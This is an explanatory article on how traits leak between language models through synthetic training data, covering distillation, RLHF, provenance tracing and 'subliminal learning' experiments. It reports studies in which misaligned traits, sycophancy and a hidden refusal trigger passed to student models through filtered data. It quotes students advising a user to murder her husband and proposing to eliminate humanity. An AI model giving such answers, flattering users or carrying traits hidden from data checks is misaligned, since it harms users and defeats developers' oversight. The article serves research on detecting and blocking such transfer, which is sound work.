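# How one model's traits leak into another's fine-tuning data, and how to block this in expert iteration and RLHF on open-weight models

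## How one model's outputs become another model's training data

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far, and writes by picking one token after another. Its behaviour depends on its training text. For the first chat models, developers paid people to write example answers and judge the results. Other language models now do much of this work. In *Lecture 7* of a 2026 course on training language models, Lambert defines synthetic data as any training data that another AI model generated at least in part. This deliberately broad definition covers questions, labels and scores as well as complete answers.

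The model that writes the data is the teacher, and the model that learns from it is the student. A developer usually wants one thing from a teacher, such as correct solutions to maths problems, but the teacher's text also reflects its other traits. A trait is any stable tendency of a model, such as a preference, a style, a false belief or a kind of misbehaviour. The student picks up some of these traits, occasionally even after the developer has deleted every example in which a reader could recognise them. This is a nuisance for people building products, and it can undermine the results of researchers who train models to find out where behaviours come from.

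### From pretraining to RLHF

A model can learn from other models' outputs as early as pretraining, the first stage of training. In this stage, the developer runs trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code through the network and repeatedly adjusts its weights so that it gives the actual next token a higher probability. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Some model-written text enters the pretraining data by accident, because the web now contains so much of it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes filters that remove mass-generated and templated pages from the web data. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and train, whether or not its training data are public. Developers also add model-written text on purpose. The Allen Institute for AI publishes both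 the weights and the data of its Olmo models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report adding instruction data and reasoning traces to a late phase of base-model training. For another phase, they had an older model, OLMo 2 Instruct 32B, write exercises about long documents.

Training after pretraining is called post-training. Its usual first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to reproduce the responses. Researchers on small budgets often do this with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Models can write both the prompts and the responses. Given a few seed examples, a model writes thousands of similar prompts, and the same model or a stronger one answers them. Stanford's Alpaca dataset, from 2023, had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens. OpenThoughts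 3, from 2025, has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens by Lambert's estimate. The SFT set for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model has about 2.27 million examples, and most of the responses were written by two other developers' models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

Distillation has two meanings. In everyday use it is SFT on a stronger model's answers. In the technical sense the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, not just the token that the teacher happened to pick. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, shows how close the two are. Write $q$ for the teacher's next-token distribution and $p$ for the student's. The loss at each position is

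$$H(q,p) = -\sum_z q(z)\log p(z) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p),$$

where $z$ runs over the vocabulary. The term $H(q)$ depends only on the teacher, so training can reduce only the second term, the KL divergence, which is zero exactly when the two distributions are equal. SFT on text sampled from the teacher pursues the same minimum with less information per token. Nothing in the formula separates the skill that the developer wanted from the habits that came with it: the loss is lowest when the student copies the teacher entirely. The amount of information still matters. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports a hidden trigger for refusals that passed weakly or not at all through sampled text, but substantially through the full probabilities.

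Both of these methods are off-policy: the student trains on responses written by another model or an older version of itself. In on-policy training, it trains on responses it has just written. Expert iteration is close to on-policy. The model writes many complete responses, or rollouts, to each prompt. The developer selects the best using a test, a reward model or a judge (a model that scores or compares another model's outputs), fine-tunes the model on them, and repeats the process. Meta's Llama 3 followed roughly this pattern for six rounds, according to Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a 2026 podcast episode with notes. A model writes every response in such a loop, and often a model does the selecting too. Before the loop begins, experimenters commonly give the model a warm start, a short round of SFT on another model's answers, because a raw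 base model produces too few good rollouts to select from.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains models for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula. In its original form, people compare pairs of responses, the developer fits a reward model to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. Many recipes add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of a reference model, though Ettinger and colleagues left it out. A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains on the pairs directly. Models can write the two responses, label the better one, or score rollouts during training. Developers use models for this work largely because they are cheaper than people. Lambert puts a human comparison at a dollar or more and a strong model's at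 less than a cent, and describes the model's comparisons as "low-noise and high-bias", meaning that they are consistent but consistently reflect the labelling model's leanings. Olmo 3's developers made many preference pairs without comparing the responses at all. They took one response from Qwen3 32B and one from the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B, and labelled the larger model's as better.

### Post-training in 2026

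In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, in a single pipeline of SFT, reward modeling and reinforcement learning, using human demonstrations and comparisons. In the Interconnects episode, Lambert reviewed four years of published recipes and observed that almost every part of that pipeline has since been replaced, and that little human demonstration data remains in SFT. Human work is still important in preference data, which the leading companies guard closely, and in the questions and reference answers of benchmarks.

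Several developers adopted multi-teacher on-policy distillation in 2026, after the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, introduced it. The developer first trains specialists in fields such as mathematics, coding and web search, each with its own SFT and reinforcement learning. A general student then writes its own responses to a mixture of prompts. For each response, the specialist in that field supplies its probabilities for the tokens, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven such teachers, the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) twelve, and *DeepSeek-V4* more than ten. For Motif 3 and Solar Open 2, matching the teacher is the whole objective at this stage. Motif's developers switched off the automatic correctness checks, so training rewarded a response only for how likely the specialist would have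 been to write it.

DeepSeek's developers also dropped the separate reward model for tasks without a checkable answer. The model in training scores its own rollouts against written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves both its writing and its scoring. Any leanings in its scoring are therefore passed back to the model itself.

The teachers and student in these recipes tend to be closely related. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) notes that the teachers are often branches of a single SFT checkpoint, and its own five specialists all descend from one Qwen model. NVIDIA's developers, whom Lambert quotes in the episode, found that this method could not merge teachers well when they came from substantially different training pipelines. A shared base also makes some traits pass more easily, as later sections show. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 instead combines three specialists by ordinary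 SFT on their written reasoning, so the student still learns from other models.

### Three routes from teacher to student

Distribution leakage occurs when a training set contains traces of its source model's output distribution that the task didn't need. Suppose that a developer asks a teacher model for worked algebra problems. The task needs correct steps, but the length of the answers, the stock opening sentence, the names in the word problems and the readiness to apologise depend on which teacher wrote them, so they are leakage. The term describes the data, whether or not the student changes. *Imprinting* (2026) uses the term "imprinting" for a shift in the student's behaviour that depends on the source model and persists after distillation.

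The simplest way for a trait to pass between models is for the teacher to display it visibly in the data and the student to copy it. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on Olmo 3's predecessor, describes synthetic instructions that mentioned a date cutoff, the point at which a model's knowledge ends. The developers noticed that such data were associated with models that made up cutoff dates and opened answers with "As an AI language model...", and they deleted those instructions. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues removed responses that mentioned other developers or cutoff dates, as well as reasoning that reflected Chinese political values. A keyword search or a judge given a clear description can find this kind of material.

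A student can also pick up a trait by generalising from related behaviour in the data that is milder or narrower than the trait. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) summarises experiments in which fine-tuning on a narrow task led to harmful or deceptive answers in unrelated contexts. For flattery, the equivalent would be a set of answers that never praise bad work but always open warmly and soften every correction. A filter for flattery would pass them all, but a student trained on them might still learn to put pleasing the user first.

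Finally, the trait may pass through statistical patterns whose content is unrelated to it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes this process, called subliminal learning, as the transmission of behavioural traits through semantically unrelated outputs, such as lists of numbers. Even checking every example would not reveal the trait, because it does not appear in the content. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* therefore argues that developers should examine where synthetic data came from as well as what it contains.

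These routes are easier to distinguish in theory than in a dataset. One set of answers can carry a trait through all of them at once, and whether data counts as "related" to the trait depends on how well the reader spots connections. Experimenters mostly work by elimination. They delete the visible examples of the trait, then anything that resembles them, and check what still transfers.

### Two explanations for one result

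Leakage matters most to an experimenter who wants to show that a training method produced a behaviour. If the training data came from a model that already had the behaviour, the student may have inherited the behaviour from that model, or the method may have produced it.

In an invented example, a researcher downloads an open-weight base model and gives it a warm start by fine-tuning it on 10,000 answers from a commercial chatbot. The researcher then runs four rounds of expert iteration, training the model on the best of sixteen rollouts per prompt, as chosen by a judge. The model praises weak essays in 5% of tests before the warm start and 30% after the final round. Either stage, or both, could have caused the increase. The judge may have favored flattering answers, which expert iteration then reinforced. The chatbot's answers may also have been flattering, in which case the warm start could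 have passed the habit on.

Testing the model again between the warm start and the first round helps, but it may not settle the cause. If the rate is already 28%, the loop did very little. If it is 6%, the cause is still unclear. The judge can select only from what the model writes, and the warm start may have made flattering rollouts slightly more common on just those prompts where the judge would later choose them. The warm start and the loop can also produce the effect together when neither would be enough alone.

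To separate inheritance from the effect of the method, the researcher has to vary the teacher and the selection one at a time. One comparison keeps the prompts but replaces the chatbot's answers with those of another teacher or of people, and another keeps the chatbot's answers but selects rollouts at random. If flattery rises with every teacher, but only when the judge selects, that suggests the method is the cause. If it rises only with the chatbot's answers, inheritance is more likely. Random selection also controls for changes that may come from fine-tuning itself, rather than from the teacher's traits or the judge. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) cites earlier findings that fine-tuning weakens a model's safety behaviour even when the data are benign.

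In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model gave up a correct answer when the user objected. The rate was 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO, although they found no overt examples of this behavior in the preference data. Training only on the Qwen pairs, which ranked a larger model's responses above a smaller one's, gave a rate of 35%, which fell to 0.6% when they reversed the labels. Both runs used the same method, prompts and responses, so DPO alone cannot account for the rise. Plain SFT on the preferred responses produced less than half of the increase, so inheritance from the model that wrote them does not fully explain it either.

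The confound can also come from pretraining data that the experimenter never sees. Ettinger and colleagues note that the leading open work on reinforcement learning started from open-weight models whose pretraining data was undisclosed. If that data included the test questions, they warn, training with meaningless rewards can raise scores as much as training with correct ones, and a study of the method then measures what the model learned in pretraining. They therefore released a version of Olmo 3 for such experiments, with the reinforcement-learning prompts checked against the earlier training data.

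A model tuned on human-written answers can still identify itself as GPT. The forum post *model self identification could be subliminally transferred* compares models tuned on GPT-4o's answers with the same models tuned on human-written answers as a control. OLMo-3-32B identified itself as GPT 70.5% of the time after tuning on GPT-4o's answers and 45.5% after tuning on the human-written ones. The 25-point difference is the effect of GPT-4o's answers. The 45.5% must have another source, most likely text by or about ChatGPT in the model's earlier training data.

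## Open models trained on ChatGPT's answers

In early 2023, Meta released LLaMA to researchers, a capable base model that had not been trained as an assistant. That March, a Stanford team fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on 52,000 examples generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The result, Alpaca, followed instructions much better than LLaMA did. Many open projects reused the method, which The Decoder's 2023 article *How ChatGPT data poisons open-source models* called the "Alpaca formula". Vicuna, Koala and GPT4All were among the best-known successors. Vicuna's developers put its quality at 90% of ChatGPT's.

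John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, objected that training on ChatGPT's answers could teach a model to make things up. Suppose an example asks for the title of the Han Solo film and gives the answer, *Solo*. A student model that already has this fact learns to state facts it has, but a student without it learns to give a title whether or not it has the fact. GPT-3.5 had more knowledge than LLaMA, so its answers could contain thousands of facts that LLaMA lacked, and LLaMA could learn to guess even if every answer was correct. The Decoder added that if the students' text spread across the web, OpenAI's models and the open ones could amplify each other's errors and biases.

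### Style transferred more readily than knowledge

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) systematically tested fine-tuning open models on ChatGPT's answers. Their main dataset combined about 50,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online, 27,000 answers from a research corpus and 10,000 exchanges from Discord channels. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of imitation data. About 70 crowd workers then compared the fine-tuned models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. The workers rated roughly 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

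The benchmark results were evidence against this. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20% before it was trained on ChatGPT's answers and 15% afterward. The 7-billion-parameter version fell from 17% to 10%. ChatGPT scored 31%. Training on more of ChatGPT's answers did not improve results on facts, coding or mathematics, but using a larger base model did.

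The results for style were different. The last column of this table compares the style of two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, which gives a rough ceiling for how closely a student model could match ChatGPT.

| Measure | LLaMA | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
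| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The students had fully picked up the authoritative tone after training on 20 million tokens. Crowd workers without expertise saw confident, well-organised answers and missed the errors, and GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends. The students also picked up one of ChatGPT's better traits, writing less toxic text than LLaMA. Gudibande and colleagues explain the gap between style and knowledge by noting that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, which uses perhaps a thousand times as much data as they had for imitation.

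Imitation can also pass on skills. Training the larger LLaMA instead on 6,000 ChatGPT-written examples modelled on Natural Questions raised its score from 20% to 27%. Reasoning data can produce larger gains. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on about 1,000 solutions from OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, which raised its score on the MATH500 benchmark from 39.8% to 53.4%. Models seem to need targeted data to learn a skill, but they pick up style from almost any data.

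Newer models trained on general conversation show much the same pattern. For *WILDCHAT-50M*, Feuer and Hegde (2025) fine-tuned one copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on answers from Qwen 2.5 72B and another on answers from Llama 3.3 70B. Over 80 test turns, the Qwen teacher used bold type 741 times and its student 808 times, while the Llama teacher used it 406 times and its student 331 times. Across ten features of layout and length, the students' counts averaged 0.91 and 1.05 times those of their own teachers, but the two students' counts differed by an average factor of 2.61. The teachers' benchmark strengths did not carry over in this way. The better teacher had the better student on only three of six benchmarks, although six is too few for a precise estimate.

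### Recognising the writer and the teacher

Chatbots' styles differ enough for a classifier to tell them apart. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five chatbots: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. It correctly identified the source of new answers 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy was still 88.9% when they removed the formatting and shuffled the words, which suggests that word choice carries much of the signal. Content carries some too, since classifiers trained on paraphrases or Chinese translations of the answers were over 91% accurate, and those trained on one-paragraph summaries were 58% accurate.

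Two further experiments tested whether students inherit these marks. In the first, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing gives 50%. In the second, they fine-tuned one copy of the base model Qwen2.5-7B on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's. A classifier told these students apart 98.9% of the time. In these experiments, how a student wrote depended far more on the fine-tuning data than on the base model.

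Identifying an unknown teacher from a student's text is harder. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on text from five candidate teachers and applied them to text from GPT-2 students. Overall similarity between the texts and the probability each teacher assigned to the student's text gave almost no information about which teacher was used. Classifiers based on recurring sequences of four parts of speech did better. They identified the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 20% for guessing.

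The task becomes much easier with an earlier version of the student for comparison. Rawat and colleagues have each candidate teacher answer a set of prompts, then measure how predictable each answer is to the student $S$ and to the earlier reference model $R$. For an answer $y_k$ from teacher $k$ to prompt $x$, the score is

$$f_k(x) = \ell_R(x,y_k) - \ell_S(x,y_k),$$

where $\ell$ is the average negative log-probability per token. A high score means that training made this teacher's writing more predictable. The subtraction matters because some teachers' text is easy for any model to predict. The method identified the teacher of all 19 students in a controlled test with four candidates, and 32 training examples were enough for it to work. It also picked DeepSeek-R1 out of ten candidates for seven publicly released students whose teacher was already known.

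However, the method's accuracy fell to zero when the researchers hid DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and used only its final answers. This is a problem for identifying commercial teachers that do not reveal their reasoning. The method is also much better at choosing among candidate teachers than at deciding whether any of them was the teacher. It made that decision correctly 83% of the time for new students of familiar teachers, and 61% for students of a new teacher. Because the score measures only what changed after $R$, it can miss traces of a teacher that $R$ had already absorbed.

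When applied to models with undisclosed training data, the method gave tentative evidence that QwQ-32B, from the developers of Qwen, had learned from DeepSeek-R1. The timing makes this possible, since DeepSeek-R1 came out between QwQ's preview and its final version. If QwQ-32B did learn from DeepSeek-R1, the two models that produced most of the SFT data for Olmo 3's reasoning model were less independent than they appear.

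### Models that give another model's name

A more obvious sign of another model's influence is that a model gets its own name wrong. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked 25 models "What model are you?" ten times each. Only 8% of the answers named the exact model, and 25.2% named a different company's model. In all ten of their answers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified itself as gpt-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude-Sonnet-5 identified itself as GPT-5. *STEMMA* (2026), which used adversarial prompts, reports that when models misstated their maker, they mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

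A model calling itself by another model's name is only weak evidence that its developer trained it on that model's answers. OLMo-3-32B often identified itself as GPT even after fine-tuning on human-written answers. Nor is a correct name evidence of clean data, because a developer can delete every mention of other companies and leave the rest of the text unchanged. Arbitrary preferences identify a model more reliably. When Yan and colleagues asked models to pick a colour of the rainbow, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose red 20 times out of 20 and Claude-Sonnet-5 chose blue 20 times out of 20. Ten multiple-choice questions of this kind were enough to identify, with 99% accuracy, which of the 25 models was answering.

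### Why a base model may not be a clean start

Even a base model, which has had no chat training, may have other models' outputs in its pretraining data, for example in text from the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use for pretraining. After correcting for the errors of AI-text detectors, it estimated that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was near zero before 2022, and has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. It ranged from 11.6% on the most central sites to 27.5% on the least connected.

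These figures describe the raw crawl, which developers filter before training. However, the filters miss some machine-generated text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports finding a page from Nepenthes, a tool that traps web crawlers in a maze of generated nonsense, in the widely used pretraining dataset FineWeb. FineWeb's language filter had scored the page as English with 98.5% confidence. Only about 3% of the archived maze pages survived FineWeb's filtering, and they came from a simple statistical generator rather than a chatbot. Still, a filter that sometimes accepts nonsense is unlikely to stop fluent chatbot prose.

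Developers who deliberately add model-written text often have a model rephrase web pages into cleaner or more instructive text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares several model families for rephrasing and checks their output for overlap with benchmark questions. In the worst case, the check flagged 0.057% of documents. This suggests that few test questions leaked, but such a check cannot detect the habits of the model that did the rephrasing.

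Even RL-Zero, the version of Olmo 3 meant for clean reinforcement-learning experiments, was trained partly on another model's output. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct rewrote code for a late phase of its pretraining, which the RL-Zero model cards do not mention. The finding does not show that RL-Zero acquired any particular trait from Qwen, but an experimenter who sees a Qwen-like habit emerge during reinforcement learning cannot assume that the reinforcement learning created it.

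Contamination of this kind distorts a comparison less than it distorts a single measurement. If two groups of models start from the same base model, they share whatever it absorbed, so that alone cannot explain a difference between them. It can still affect the size of the difference, because a habit already latent in the base model may take very little fine-tuning to bring out. Important results are therefore worth repeating on a base model with a different training history. A base model from before 2022 would have been trained on almost no chatbot text, but it would be far weaker than current models.

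### What provenance records can show

A provenance record lists the models and datasets that went into a model, and what each one was used for. Few developers publish a complete one, so Adhikesaven and colleagues built ModSleuth, an AI agent system that reconstructs the record from papers, model cards, dataset pages and code. It repeats the search for every model and dataset it finds. Starting from four unusually well-documented releases (Olmo 3, Nemotron 3 Super, DR Tulu and SmolLM3), it recovered 1,060 dependencies that a second AI check verified against the sources. Some chains of dependencies were eight steps long. ModSleuth traced Olmo 3 alone back to 90 models from outside the Allen Institute, a few of which were used only to guide decisions or in evaluations.

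Most of these connections would not appear in a family tree of model weights. Across the full graph for the four releases, 28 verified links involved one model inheriting another's weights, while 350 involved operations on training data, such as generating or filtering it. The main paper on DR Tulu names OpenAI models as the source of its training data, but an appendix also mentions data from ScholarQA, a system whose code uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. SmolLM3 was trained on mathematical web pages selected by a classifier that was itself trained on Llama 3's ratings. In several cases, the developers had not known about a dependency.

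Records like these can show that a model was involved, but not that it wasn't. ModSleuth finds only what developers have publicly declared, so Adhikesaven and colleagues describe their graphs as a lower bound. They warn that a model such as Qwen3 may seem to have few dependencies because its developers disclosed little. Records also don't show how strongly a source affected the result. Llama's ratings may have left no detectable trace in SmolLM3 or may have shifted its whole selection of mathematical text, and only an experiment that changes the source can show which.

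Provenance is still useful because some traits pass through data that show no sign of them. A researcher who learns that Qwen rewrote part of the base model's data has a reason to pick a teacher from another family, and also a judge, since judges can favour models related to themselves. Many developers of open-weight models publish the weights but not the data, so researchers know far less about where those models' data came from.

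## A preference for owls passed on through lists of numbers

Experiments with lists of numbers are the best-known evidence that a trait can pass through data that show no sign of it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues prompted a language model to love owls and had it write number sequences. When they fine-tuned another copy of the model on those numbers, the copy became far more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. *Nature* published a later version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in April 2026.

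### The owl experiment

In the main experiment of *Subliminal Learning*, the teacher and the student were both GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. The researchers gave the teacher a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's messages, without changing its weights. The prompt began "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." They then asked it to continue short sequences of numbers and collected 30,000 completions.

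A filter deleted every completion that broke a strict number format, so no mention of an owl could get through. It removed between 23% and 38% of the completions, depending on the teacher. The researchers drew 10,000 of the remaining completions at random, which kept the datasets for different animals the same size. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on these examples and asked it questions such as "What's your favorite animal?"

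The two controls were GPT-4.1 nano before any fine-tuning and a student fine-tuned on 10,000 number sequences from GPT-4.1 nano without a system prompt. The second control shows how much of any change comes simply from fine-tuning on numbers. According to a Nature Asia press release, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the student of a teacher that had no favourite. The preference also transferred when the researchers created the teacher by fine-tuning instead of prompting.

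"Preference" is a loose word for what the student acquired. A LessWrong reader who repeated the experiment also asked for the model's least favourite animal. The student answered "owl" with a probability of about 1%, whereas "owl" was not among the original model's twenty most likely answers. Part of the effect may therefore be a general tendency to write the word "owl", although the student named the owl as its favourite with a probability of 93%. Some students answer with more than a single word. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives the example "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The original researchers also noticed spillover, and mentioned that a model trained on owl numbers might come to like other birds more.

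### Misalignment, code and reasoning

Cloud and colleagues repeated the procedure with a misaligned teacher, one that gives harmful answers to ordinary questions. The students still produced harmful answers, even though numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, had been removed. Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* takes its title from a student's advice to a user who had had enough of her husband. Another student, asked what it would do as ruler of the world, proposed ending suffering by eliminating humanity.

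Few developers fine-tune on random numbers, so the researchers also tried code and step-by-step solutions to maths problems. The animal preferences transferred through code. For the maths experiment, the researchers kept only solutions that reached the right answer through harmless-looking reasoning, which is close to how a careful developer would filter a teacher's solutions. The student of the misaligned teacher still became misaligned, and the students of aligned teachers did not.

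Reasoning written in ordinary language is more likely to contain a subtle hint of the trait than a list of three-digit numbers is. The number experiments are therefore clearer evidence that a trait can pass between models without meaningful content, though the reasoning experiment is more relevant to practice.

### Searching the data for the trait

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected, in Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, that the filters had left meaningful references to the traits in the data. Cloud and colleagues had looked for such references by prompting language models to classify the examples by trait, placing examples in a model's prompt to see whether it could pick up the trait without training, and reading many examples themselves. None of these methods reliably revealed the traits.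 Cloud told Scientific American that even the model that had written the numbers could not tell them apart better than chance.

A failed search for owl-related meaning in the numbers proves little by itself, because a better detector might find it. Training a different student model on the numbers is more informative, because any capable model should be able to learn from such meaning, even if it were faint.

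### The shared base

Most other models did not pick up the preference from the numbers. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher transferred its preferences to GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from a different developer. The full-size, mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1 all use the same tokenizer, yet the researchers found that traits did not pass from one version to another. This counts against a LessWrong reader's suggestion that tokenizers might be responsible, since Qwen2.5 splits numbers into single digits and OpenAI's models probably read up to three digits as one token.

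GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, because traits did pass between them. Cloud and colleagues think OpenAI probably trained both from the same checkpoint. If so, the exception supports the rule, because both models started from the same weights. Outsiders cannot check this, as OpenAI has not published the models' history.

According to the abstract of the *Nature* version, the two base models must be the same "or behaviourally matched", so identical weights are not strictly required. A later section covers transfer between different families of open-weight models. Still, it is easy to use the same base model for teacher and student by accident. The multi-teacher recipes of 2026 often start every teacher and the student from a single checkpoint, and a model that trains on its own earlier answers always shares a base with its teacher.

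### Why imitation pulls the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why a shared start matters. A simplified version needs only a few lines. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights from which both models start. The teacher takes one small gradient step to reduce some loss $L_T$, such as its loss on the sentence "My favorite animal is the owl". Call the resulting change in its weights

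$$\Delta = -\eta\,\nabla L_T(\theta_0),$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive step size.

The student, still at $\theta_0$, now imitates the teacher on some unrelated inputs. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the model's outputs on those inputs, a matrix that gives the change in each output for a small change in each weight. To first order, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by $J\Delta$. If the student takes a small step to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by

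$$\Delta_S = \alpha\,J^{\top}J\Delta,$$

with $\alpha$ another small positive step size. The inner product of the two updates is

$$\Delta\cdot\Delta_S = \alpha\,\Delta^{\top}J^{\top}J\Delta = \alpha\,|J\Delta|^2 \ge 0.$$

Since $\Delta$ points down the slope of the teacher's loss, the student's own value of that loss changes by about

$$\nabla L_T\cdot\Delta_S = -\frac{\alpha}{\eta}\,|J\Delta|^2 \le 0.$$

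So, to first order, imitating the teacher on any inputs cannot make the student worse at the teacher's objective. The inputs enter the formula only through $J$, and they don't have to concern owls. The matrix $J$ turns the teacher's change of weights into a change of outputs, and $J^{\top}$ turns that back into a change of weights for the student. Applying $J$ and then $J^{\top}$ can shrink the original change or alter its direction, but cannot reverse it. The student makes no first-order progress towards the objective only when $J\Delta = 0$, which means the teacher's update left its outputs on these inputs unchanged.

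A student with different starting weights has a different Jacobian, so the mapping from the teacher's weight change to its outputs no longer matches the mapping from outputs back to the student's weights. The gap between the student's outputs and the teacher's also includes every difference that existed before the teacher acquired the trait. The dot product of the student's weight update with the teacher's could therefore be positive or negative.

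When a language model learns to match next-token probabilities, the KL divergence replaces the squared difference. The student's step then becomes $\alpha\,J^{\top}FJ\Delta$, where $F$ is the covariance matrix of the token distribution. A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the inner product still cannot be negative.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes that the two models share a starting point, that each takes a single small step, and that the student imitates the teacher's complete, unaltered outputs. In the language-model experiments, training took many steps, and the students learned from sampled text instead of full probabilities. Sampling adds noise but no consistent bias, because the average gradient over many samples from a distribution equals the gradient for the distribution itself. Filtering can add a bias because it changes the distribution that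 the student imitates, and the proof does not cover the changed distribution.

The main owl experiment departs even further from the theorem's assumptions. Its teacher was given a system prompt and its weights were unchanged, so $\Delta$ was zero. The theorem applies only to the extent that the prompt changes the model's outputs the way a small weight change would. It fits the replication with fine-tuned teachers better.

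The theorem also doesn't establish how large the effect will be. A reader on LessWrong objected that, in a model with billions of weights, one would expect the student's update to be almost perpendicular to the teacher's, with no visible effect on which animals the student prefers. The theorem doesn't rule that out. One of the paper's authors agreed that the theorem alone would not have led them to predict their results, but defended it for showing that the effect depends on how the teacher's weights are related to the student's, which was not obvious beforehand.

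### A digit classifier that never saw a digit

A much smaller network shows the same effect more starkly. Cloud and colleagues built a classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images, with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs that had no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher on the images using only the digit outputs. The student started from the same initial weights and learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs, without seeing any handwritten digits or the teacher's digit outputs. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), it still classified over 50% of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing.

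This is possible because all the outputs use the same hidden layers. Matching the extra outputs moves the student's hidden layers towards the teacher's. The digit outputs still have the weights that both models started with, so they can use the changed layers. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested this account on a similar network. The student reached 75.2% with shared initial weights and 9.5% with different ones. Training only the hidden layers gave nearly the full effect, 73.1%, while training only the output layer gave 8.4%, the same as no training. Random noise also worked better as an input than real images of digits, perhaps because noise activates more of the network.

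*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) uses this classifier to study training after the first step, where the theorem no longer applies. Kitkana and Arora trained students from 100 random seeds on images of random noise. The students' accuracy at recognizing digits averaged 55.3% and ranged from 26% to 76%. At each step, the researchers compared the direction imitation pushed the student with the direction that would have improved its digit recognition. The two agreed on 78% of steps, but only slightly. Their average cosine similarity was 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

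The LessWrong reader was therefore right about the angle, at least in this small network, but the effect was still large. To check that the slight agreement was the cause, Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each update that pointed towards better digit recognition. Accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the students matched the extra outputs just as well as before. The small effect of each update had added up over training because its direction was consistent. Li and colleagues reach a similar explanation using algebra. They split each later step into a part that always helps and other parts that they treat as noise averaging out to zero, an assumption that is plausible but that they don't prove.

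### The effect varies widely between setups

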